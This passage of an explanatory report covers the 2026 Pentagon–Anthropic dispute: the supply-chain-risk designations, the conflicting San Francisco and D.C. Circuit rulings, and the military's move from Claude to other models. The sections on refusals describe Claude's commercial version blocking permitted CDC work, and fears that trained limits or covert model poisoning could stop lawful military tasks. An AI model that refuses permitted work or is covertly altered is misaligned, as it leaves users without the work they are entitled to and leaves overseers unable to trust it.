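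The fear of poisoning also fits badly with the Pentagon's demand for an "all lawful uses" clause. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic could covertly alter a model in advance, whatever the Pentagon's contractual rights, in which case the clause would not have protected anyone. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the clause. That goes a bit far, since Hegseth had offered that bargain in February. But it is hard to see why he would have offered it to a company he suspected of sabotage.

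### Would Claude refuse military tasks?

Anthropic openly limits what Claude will do, and the Pentagon worried that one of those limits might stop the model at a bad moment. This argument doesn't assume that Anthropic was plotting anything. The limits come in three forms, which work differently in the commercial version of Claude and in Claude Gov.

| | Training | Monitoring software | Usage policy |
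|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Behavior that Claude learns while Anthropic trains it | A program that checks activity as people use Claude | Contract terms that the customer accepts |
| Commercial version | Claude may refuse a request | The software may step in | The full list of banned uses |
| Claude Gov | Claude refuses less often | The software records risk scores and can't step in | Fewer bans, but both usage restrictions |

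The two usage restrictions exist only in the contract. At the May argument, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic could not build the ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said this wasn't currently possible, partly because the model would need information about whether a human was involved in the decision, Courthouse News reported. If the Pentagon had ignored the ban, it would have broken its contract, but Claude might well have kept working.

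Limits trained into the model are different because they affect the user directly. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of broad principles. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, said this leads the model to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Katsas quoted him in the D.C. Circuit's September opinion.

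Nobody can list in advance everything that a model trained this way will decline to do. An intelligence officer with a lawful but intrusive surveillance task could reasonably wonder whether Claude would decline to help out of respect for privacy.

The government's main example came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. During the contract talks, Amodei emailed Michael that the problem was "now almost resolved". The district court found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

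Harlow argued that the CDC had been trying to do something permitted and a guardrail had stopped it. He said the Pentagon feared the same thing would happen when the safety of troops and civilians was at risk. Lin objected that the CDC had been using a commercial model. The incident shows that Anthropic's safeguards can block legitimate government work by accident, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which the Pentagon tested for itself.

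The D.C. Circuit majority gave the refusals much more weight. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He also cited a recent dispute about an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk of the kind Section 4713 covers. In summarizing the ruling, Katsas relied on limits Anthropic admits to and did not accuse the company of planning sabotage.

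This is the Pentagon's strongest reason because it rests on something that has happened, but it is less clear that it justified Hegseth's demand. Harlow told Lin that the Pentagon had never asked Anthropic for a special model and only wanted to use the product without outside limitations. An "all lawful uses" clause governs what the Pentagon may ask of Claude, so if Anthropic had signed on February 27, it would not have removed any of the limits trained into the model.

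Changing suppliers would not remove the problem either, because other leading AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests. When a model refuses too much, users notice and the developer can correct it, as Anthropic did for the CDC. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic had heard only praise from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage restrictions.

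### The question about a military operation

Michael's last complaint in the memo was that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. On March 17, he said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made the comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software to support operations.

The operation was probably the January 2026 capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, which Hegseth raised with Amodei when they met in February. Press reports said the military used Claude in the capture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might not approve of some uses.

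At the July hearing, Lin asked what the executive's question had been. According to Parloff, Harlow said it was "not suitable" for the public record because it concerned active military operations. He insisted that the executive had asked whether the use was right, not just whether Claude was a good tool for the job. He said that the contractor had been concerned that anyone would ask, and that a "corporate moral judgment" like this one might end up in a future model.

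Lin was not persuaded because the administrative record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, had a moral or legal objection, or was worried about something else. Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it, and the government did not dispute that he said so. He also wrote in his public statement of February 26 that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

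The executive's question and Amodei's denial can both be genuine, since people in the same company disagree. A suspicious official might trust an unguarded remark to a contractor more than a chief executive's assurance when a contract is at stake. But the remark was a single question from one executive, and nobody acted on it.

The judges also understood the incident differently. Katsas described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in the operation. Michael had written in his memo that the contract's terms "clearly permitted" the use. If Michael was right, the usage restrictions did not block the military's use of Claude, and the incident is evidence of an executive's attitude more than of any gap in what the Pentagon could do. The government has kept the question itself secret, so outsiders can't really settle this.

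### Was Anthropic's conduct a reason for distrust?

Harlow accepted that the government needed "articulable facts" to justify its loss of trust. Parloff reported that, besides the refused clause and the question about the operation, Harlow cited Anthropic's decision to make the dispute public in late February, an internal message hostile to the Pentagon's leaders, and worries about how the company safeguarded classified details.

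The message was Amodei's staff memo about OpenAI's deal, in which he also called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies", a harsh thing to write about a customer. The government's index dates the article that revealed the memo to March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination. The district court found no sign that officials knew of the memo when he signed, so at most it confirmed a suspicion they already had.

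Both sides had been talking to the press. In private emails, Amodei complained about public statements by senior administration officials, and both he and Michael wrote of the "noise" in the news. Anthropic did put public pressure on a customer during a negotiation. Many buyers would hold that against a supplier, but it is poor evidence that the supplier would sabotage its own product.

Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, argued to Lin that the company's public stand on two contract terms was evidence against its being a saboteur. A saboteur, he said, would promise anything the Pentagon wanted and then carry out the sabotage. That seems right to me as a matter of incentives.

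A milder distrust is easier to defend. A company with strong moral views might sincerely let them shape how it trains its models, and the military might not like the result. But this is the same worry about refusals, and it doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to be hostile. Lin concluded that "trust" was the only factor left that set Anthropic apart from other AI suppliers. The D.C. Circuit majority instead emphasized Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

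### The March 4 email and the work on Mythos

On March 4, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". He had gone through the contract with the Pentagon's attorneys and had seen Amodei's latest draft ("thanks for being fast"). He appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work because he was running out of time. Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as a hostile party, and the day before, Hegseth had signed the determination.

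The government argued that the email helped its case, because officials bent on punishing Anthropic for its public statements would not have kept negotiating. The district court disagreed. In Lin's view, Michael was quietly working toward a deal while Hegseth made a public example of the company. Either way, Michael was preparing to resume military use of Claude under a new contract, which people don't usually do with a company they suspect of sabotage.

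The government's later interest in Mythos raises a similar doubt. Lin cited reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying the model in April, and wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. In July she had asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude. Harlow objected that the answer might involve confidential information and that later events were outside the record. He said he was not authorized to answer substantively that day, Parloff reported.

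A good reply to all this is that a buyer can want a capable product and still distrust its terms. Thayer's complaint about operational uncertainty is a version of this argument. The argument also explains Michael's email, since he wanted Claude on terms that would end the uncertainty and thought he was about to get them. It is consistent with the case of Mythos too, because Anthropic's two restrictions hardly matter when an agency is looking for vulnerabilities in its own software.

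The reply works only for a risk that comes from the contract, which a better contract would remove. Signing a contract would not stop a company that intended to poison its model, and an agency that feared hidden code from Anthropic would be reckless to run the company's newest model on its networks. Michael may sincerely have found Anthropic's terms intolerable, but his email makes it much harder to believe that he thought the company would sabotage Claude.

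If the problem was Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon could have bought from another company. Its lawyers objected that Claude could still reach the Pentagon through other contractors, but the district court pointed out that this concern appears nowhere in Michael's memo.

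## What did the courts decide?

Two federal courts reviewed the measures against Anthropic and reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the February 27 directives and the Section 3252 designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Differences between the two statutes explain part of the split, but the courts also disagreed about the Constitution.

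### Two cases and the orders in force on June 13

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can review a Section 4713 exclusion. The Washington case challenged the Section 4713 designation, and the San Francisco case challenged everything else. Neither court was reviewing the other's rulings. Appeals from Judge Lin's rulings in the San Francisco case go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, as the law firm Jones Walker explained to clients.

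Lin ruled first, granting a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. The radio station WFMD quoted her as writing that the injunction "restores the status quo", leaving the government free to take any lawful step it could have taken before the posts. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit docketed the appeal on April 2, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the D.C. Circuit.

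Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit for similar relief on March 11, with evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as Krumins and Ligon quote the order. The United States was then at war with Iran.

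That spring, Judge Lin considered a presidential order to every agency and a boycott that the government's own lawyers would not defend, while the judges in Washington considered only what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy for Pentagon work. The Washington panel's refusal of a stay did not settle whether the government had acted lawfully. Judge Henderson, who was on that panel, concluded in September that the designation was illegal.

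The Pentagon reaffirmed the Section 4713 designation on June 3, and Anthropic's second petition was a protective one, Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. A protective petition is filed in case a court treats the later decision as a separate one that nobody challenged in time.

When Hegseth wrote on June 13 that Anthropic was out "forever", one of his two designations was in force and Lin had suspended the other.

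| Measure | On June 13 | After both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Suspended | Unlawful; a permanent injunction against carrying it out |
| Hegseth's February 27 post, including the boycott | Suspended | Void |
| Section 3252 designation | Suspended | Void |
| Section 4713 designation | In force | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The August ruling in San Francisco

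Lin decided the case on August 27 by summary judgment, without a trial, because the key facts were not in dispute. In a 59-page order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment and due process claims and on most of its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to follow their own rules and give real reasons for their decisions.

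Some of the faults Lin found were procedural. Hegseth had stated, as Section 3252 requires, that nothing less intrusive would do, but she found no sign in the record that anyone had looked for an alternative. His six notices to congressional committees were identical and did not discuss any alternatives. She also held that the Pentagon had broken its own regulations by relying on Michael's risk assessment.

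The government called these errors harmless. It cited Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action" and noted that Congress had not asked for more information. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more, and that nobody could say what Congress would have done with a proper briefing.

Lin also concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. The government relied on *Biden v. Texas*, a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with officials preferring an outcome before they had finished the paperwork. Lin noted that the agency in that case took six weeks to reach its decision and had considered the question once before. In Anthropic's case, Michael wrote his memo one working day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin thought a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the census was a better comparison. In that case, the Supreme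 Court rejected an official explanation that did not match how the decision had been made.

Michael's "very close" email of March 4 was not part of the official record. Courts reviewing an agency normally keep to that record, but they may go outside it when there are signs of bad faith. Lin admitted the email on that basis and added that she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker. Lin replied that the faults in that case were purely procedural, whereas the Pentagon had no substantive grounds against Anthropic under Section 3252. She voided the designation and Hegseth's directive. She also ordered a permanent injunction, because voiding the Pentagon's decisions would not stop other agencies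 from going back to Trump's order.

The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little harm, since it was still speaking freely and its valuation had gone up. Lin thought this showed only that her preliminary injunction had worked. She refused to delay the permanent injunction, even for seven days.

In her ruling, Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier and left every agency free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

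Anthropic also lost outright on one claim, that the president had no power under any statute or the Constitution to tell all agencies to stop using a company's technology. Lin found that the company had mentioned a few procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority. She objected to his order because he gave it to punish speech and did so without due process. A future president with a legitimate reason might be able to give a very similar order.

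The agencies that had taken no action against Claude were the only ones to win on every claim. The five that had taken only interim steps won on a narrower claim but lost on both constitutional claims.

### The September ruling in Washington

In May, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion and had not retaliated against anyone (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). At the May 19 argument, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for a milder measure first, and that an obvious one was not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the Pentagon's needs. The headline of Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) suggests that the judges doubted Anthropic's case.

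The opinion lists fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs supporting Anthropic, from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. It lists one supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* (Miller, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic told the court that Lin's ruling should carry weight, which the government disputed. So when the judges ruled on September 25, they knew how the San Francisco case had ended.

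Katsas, joined by Rao, rejected every challenge. Trump appointed both of them. Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, dissented.

The courts split over what the law means by a supply-chain risk. The definition in Section 4713 mixes plainly hostile acts, such as sabotage, with broader words such as "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic read all of it as describing hostile acts. Katsas and Rao thought the words required no bad motive. They took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. They wrote that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives the fullest account of this part of the opinion. CCIA is a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

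On that reading, Anthropic's case was weak, because the company admits it trains Claude to decline some tasks. A supplier that builds refusals into a product controls how the product works and denies the customer some uses of it.

Henderson used the same methods of interpretation, along with the law's legislative history, and reached the opposite answer. She wrote that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to CCIA. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She also objected to where the majority's definition leads. A contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce" a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. (The case summary by Krumins and Ligon has her arguing that Anthropic *did* fall within the definition, apparently because of a missing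 "not".)

The text partly supports each side. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" imply hostility, and readers usually interpret a general term at the end of a list as similar to the items before it. But the same list includes "extract data", which does not specify a motive.

Henderson's point about consequences is harder to answer. Nearly all commercial software has a license that forbids some uses, and every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Most of the Pentagon's software suppliers would therefore seem to qualify as supply-chain risks under the majority's definition. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a particular supplier was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, but this requirement limits the Pentagon only if judges are willing to check those findings.

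In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat. He conceded that legislative history does not settle a case. Many judges distrust it because a senator's remarks at a hearing, unlike a statute's words, were never put to a vote.

Both courts could be right on this issue. Section 3252 defines the risk in terms of an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. That definition does not include "manipulate", the word Katsas's argument depended on, and "subvert" is very hard to read as neutrally as he read "manipulate". Lin could therefore hold that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit held that it was under a different law.

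### Punished for speech, or excluded over a contract term?

To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Both courts accepted the first two points. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, and that excluding Claude was plainly a serious step. The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech caused the exclusion.

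Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. It acted against Anthropic only when the company refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Katsas concluded that the dispute was essentially contractual and that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to stay in a relationship it thought dangerous.

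He could have added that Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei published his refusal. Hegseth named the penalty for rejecting a term and imposed it after Anthropic rejected the term, so he appears to have acted because of the rejection.

Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing officials. Michael's memo supported her view, because it listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. If the only problem was an unsigned clause, it is hard to see why an official assessing software security would mention the supplier's press coverage.

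The judges also disagreed about Hegseth's February 27 post, which attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling". Katsas wrote that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether officials acted lawfully, and that the post was mostly about the clause anyway. Lin treated the post as evidence of Hegseth's intent. She had some reason to, since he ordered the designation in it before any of the formal reasons existed.

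The burden of proof also mattered. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to prove the cause. Lin held that the company had made an initial case, which the government then had to rebut and failed to. She also declined to apply the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which weighs a government employee's speech against the government's interests as an employer and which courts have extended to contractors. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

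Some of the conflict between the rulings arises because the courts were not judging all the same measures. The D.C. Circuit had no power over Trump's order or the boycott. Lin's finding is most convincing on those two measures, because a disagreement over military contract terms hardly explains why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to turn down Claude.

But Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory, and that finding does conflict with the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Hegseth made both designations on March 3. In both courts, the Pentagon drew its reasons largely from Michael's memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). One of the courts is probably wrong about why he acted, since it is only barely possible that he signed one designation to punish criticism and the other to protect the military. Henderson did not take a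 side because, having decided that the statute did not authorize the designation, she did not need to reach the First Amendment.

The majority's reasoning also has a gap. Katsas based the security risk largely on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, but the contract term he gave as the Pentagon's motive would have left those limits in place. Connecting the two requires predicting how Anthropic's values will shape its next model, and a motive to punish is easiest to hide in predictions of this kind.

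### Was notice after the fact enough?

The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a person or company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important. In an emergency, the hearing can come later.

Anthropic got no hearing before either designation. Lin held that this violated due process. She found a serious risk that the government had made a mistake, and no urgency that justified acting before a hearing. The D.C. Circuit majority found no violation, because the Pentagon "promptly notified" the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave it a fair opportunity to contest them.

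The statutes partly explain this. Section 4713 allows late notice in urgent cases, and the Pentagon did eventually reconsider, concluding with its June 3 decision. Section 3252 gives the supplier no chance to respond at any stage, so Lin had no later hearing under that statute to weigh against the lack of an earlier one.

The courts disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none, while the majority accepted that Hegseth could act immediately. One can argue, in support of the majority, that a six-month phase-out is compatible with an emergency, because nobody can pull a system out of wartime operations overnight and an official might still want to stop new purchases at once. It is less clear why Hegseth couldn't have given Anthropic a few days to respond, since he had given it three days to accept the clause.

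A late hearing is also useful only if the official can still be persuaded. In San Francisco, the government's lawyers argued that the procedural errors did no harm because Hegseth was committed to his decision. If that was true, Anthropic had little hope of changing his mind in the spring, after he had defended the decision publicly and in two courts. The majority still considered the opportunity to be heard fair.

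### How far should judges defer?

Both courts said they owed the government deference on national security. The majority in Washington held that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" when a case involves national security assessments, according to CCIA, which quotes the opinion. It found reasonable support for Hegseth in the record, namely Claude's past refusals and the dispute about an overseas operation.

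Lin gave the government less deference because she doubted that security was its real reason. Courts defer on the assumption that an official has made a judgment, and she thought the judgment here came after the decision. She called the government's invocation of national security "empty" and wrote that it was "not a blank check" for punishing critics.

Thayer, who wrote the one brief on the government's side, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by saying "national security", but complained that she gave too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier it depends on. This is a fair criticism of some of the order. For example, Lin noted that the government had been under her preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm. But the Section 4713 designation was in force for almost all of that time, so the Pentagon still had a legal way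 to keep Claude out of its systems. The absence of harm is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened with neither designation in place.

The majority's approach has a different weakness, which is that judges who defer heavily to an official's stated reasons will rarely discover that he had others. Lin found her evidence of pretext in the timing, drafts and emails, which judges who start by assuming good faith have little reason to examine closely.

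### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Courts rarely grant en banc review, and usually do so when a panel has departed from precedent or the question is exceptionally important.

In asking the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority's definition gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also cited the conflict with District Judge Lin's ruling. That conflict does not oblige the D.C. Circuit to act, but it does show that the constitutional questions are open to serious dispute.

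By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent does give the full court an alternative it could adopt. If the court took the case and accepted her reading of the statute, it would strike down the designation and might never have to decide whether Hegseth was punishing speech.

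The San Francisco case may also continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the day after Lin's ruling that the government was likely to appeal. The government's earlier appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction, which the final judgment has replaced. An appeal from that judgment would go to the Ninth Circuit, which is not bound by the D.C. Circuit's rulings on retaliation or due process. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about decisions the same official made on the same day. The Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts.

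## Did Claude leave the military's systems, and what did the ban cost?

Claude left all or nearly all of the military's classified systems, but apparently not until around the end of September. When Hegseth wrote in June that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out, the deadline for removing its products was still more than three months away. The ban caused contractors a lot of rework and confusion. Anthropic warned that it might lose billions of dollars in 2026, but a judge soon suspended most of the ban.

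### What was still in use on June 13

The Pentagon could not drop Claude quickly because it was using Claude in a war. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Pentagon would need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

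Palantir's Maven targeting system was probably the hardest system to remove Claude from. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which relied partly on a Bloomberg story from May, described Claude as deeply integrated into Maven. The Pentagon began testing rival models in early March to see which ones 25 of its "power users" preferred, and the tests continued through the spring. On June 8, five days before Hegseth's post, Tech Times reported that the choice of a replacement was still unsettled.

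Vincent reported that Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Palantir could have made the switch in early summer, before or after Hegseth's post, so it's hard to say whether Maven was still running on Claude when he posted.

At least one part of the Pentagon, the NSA, still had an Anthropic model. Some of its analysts lost access to Mythos later that month because of the Commerce Department's directive, not Hegseth's ban.

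Contractors probably had Claude too. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors an urgent notice to check their systems and remove every Anthropic product by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Breaking Defense's story. The laboratory may have wanted some firms to confirm that they had nothing to remove, but it probably wouldn't have sent the notice if it thought the removal was complete.

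Anthropic had always reached the military mostly through Palantir and cloud providers, so ending its direct dealings with the Pentagon removed the smaller part of its presence there. A defender of Hegseth could say that he meant the business relationship, not every copy of the software. That is partly fair, since Anthropic could not get new Pentagon contracts in June.

Judge Lin's injunction barely slowed the phase-out. It left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, which suggests that officials could tolerate it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The main practical effect came from Davies's replacement memorandum of April 2, which restarted the 180-day period and extended the deadline by about four weeks. On June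 13, about 80 days remained under the old deadline and 108 under the new one.

### The replacements

The Pentagon replaced Claude with several models. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the lead in AI changes every month, "maybe every week". He asked what would have happened if that model had been Google's Gemini and it had fallen behind.

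| Model | Classified systems | GenAI.mil, the unclassified staff portal | Maven users' opinion, according to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Agreement announced February 27 | Added August 31 | Liked newer versions "a lot better" than Claude |
| Grok (xAI) | Contract reported before the ban | Added August 31 | "Way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude |
| Gemini (Google) | Among the models tested from March | Available since December 2025 | He did not compare it |

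*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the August additions as "long-anticipated". Staff who used only the portal therefore had Gemini as their only leading model for six months after the ban.

According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unfettered flexibility, then hastily added surveillance guardrails of the kind Anthropic had wanted. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported OpenAI's account that it had sought protections on both surveillance and autonomous weapons from the start but later had to amend the agreement. Altman said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei had regrets about that day too, and apologized for his staff memo, which had also suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving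 Trump "dictator-like praise".

If Scientific American's report is right, within days the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic's replacement, something close to the surveillance limits it had refused Anthropic, one of the two restrictions in dispute. The exact wording matters because Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's last offer as too easy to disregard, and OpenAI may have accepted something similar. Still, the amendment to OpenAI's contract makes it harder to argue that the military couldn't work with a supplier that wanted such limits in its contract.

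Michael said the change of models had "been great". His report of what Maven users thought is plausible, since OpenAI and xAI had been releasing better models all year. But he had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo against it, so he was hardly neutral. He was also comparing "newer versions" of ChatGPT with whichever version of Claude those users had used. The military was removing Claude, so it presumably wasn't installing Anthropic's latest models, and the comparison is weak evidence of which company's current model was better.

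Officials who spoke to Vincent anonymously that week had mixed feelings about their tools. One had banned staff from bringing in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with it gets as much done as four hours on government systems.

The official mostly blamed the portal, GenAI.mil, which couldn't work inside the official's inbox and offered no way to connect other software to its models. The official also couldn't build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), though in July the GenAI.mil task force had been teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them. Claude might have been nearly as frustrating under the same limits.

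### Was the removal finished on time?

On September 10, with 19 days left, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and said the rest would be done by the end of the month. In October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced" and that the change had had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

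Sankar was well placed to know, because his company had to do much of the replacing, but he also had an obvious reason to reassure a major customer that it had gone smoothly. His account fits Michael's forecast, and Claude was probably gone from Maven by then. The claim of "no operational impact" is harder to accept without an account from the people who used the system in combat. Even if it is true, the military took months to make the change and kept Claude in the meantime, so a smooth transition doesn't show that the Pentagon could have managed an immediate one.

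Michael expected to move everything, so his timetable left Davies little room to grant lasting exemptions in classified systems. Michael's figure did not cover contractors' own computers, where a programmer might use Claude to write code for a military product. Removal is much harder to verify on those computers, and the Pentagon depends largely on what the contractors certify.

Whether the exclusion will last "forever" is a separate question, but better relations with the White House had not changed the Pentagon's position by the fall. On September 2, Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company was "back on the right side". Michael posted the next day that Anthropic was still a designated risk, both at the Pentagon and for the "Defense Industrial Base", meaning the companies that supply it. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick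 comments*, also noted that Anthropic had been giving Tom Brown, a cofounder, a larger role with the White House after personality differences under Amodei had made the conflict worse.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling kept Anthropic out, and the company's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Whether the exclusion lasts "forever" probably depends more on who runs the Pentagon than on the courts. The Pentagon could keep buying from others even if Anthropic won, and a later defense secretary could lift the designation if it lost.

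Michael's case for using several models also weakens the case for a permanent ban. If the leading model can change every week, the Pentagon will sometimes want Anthropic's newest one. Adding it should also be easier now that the Pentagon has set up its systems to run models from competing companies.

### What it cost contractors

Many contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government or had used Claude to make those products. Judge Lin found it undisputed that, before her injunction, defense contractors using Claude had begun to review their dependence on Anthropic and many were looking to end it.

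The *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which TechNet and three other technology associations filed in the D.C. Circuit on April 22, described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of the associations' members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Others spent weeks trying to work out what social media posts and shifting official statements required of them.

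Part of the trouble was a standard contract clause, which the associations read as applying a Section 4713 designation to anything a contractor uses in performing the contract. A company could fairly easily find a product that sends questions to Claude and connect it to another model. A product containing code that Claude helped write a year earlier would be much harder to deal with. Rewriting all of that code would be expensive and, if it works, would have little benefit. The associations said their members had no clear guidance on such cases.

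These groups wanted the court to strike down the designation, so they had a reason to describe the damage in strong terms. But the government did not dispute the evidence that contractors were reconsidering Claude, and some rework was inevitable once the Pentagon told them to remove it. Diversifying the Pentagon's models, which Michael thought it should have done anyway, would also have required some of this work, though contractors could have added a second model without removing Claude.

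The associations also predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. In October a bipartisan group of 17 former US officials told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). So far the ban does not appear to have deterred the largest AI companies. OpenAI and xAI expanded their work with the Pentagon after it, and Google's Gemini stayed on the portal. A better test would be a supplier that has to decide whether to refuse a contract term, knowing what happened to Anthropic. It might quietly give in or never bid, and outsiders would have trouble noticing either.

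There may be a similar effect on speech. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned the San Francisco court that the measures could discourage professional debate about how people might misuse AI. Lin took that warning seriously, but this effect is just as hard to measure.

### What it cost Anthropic

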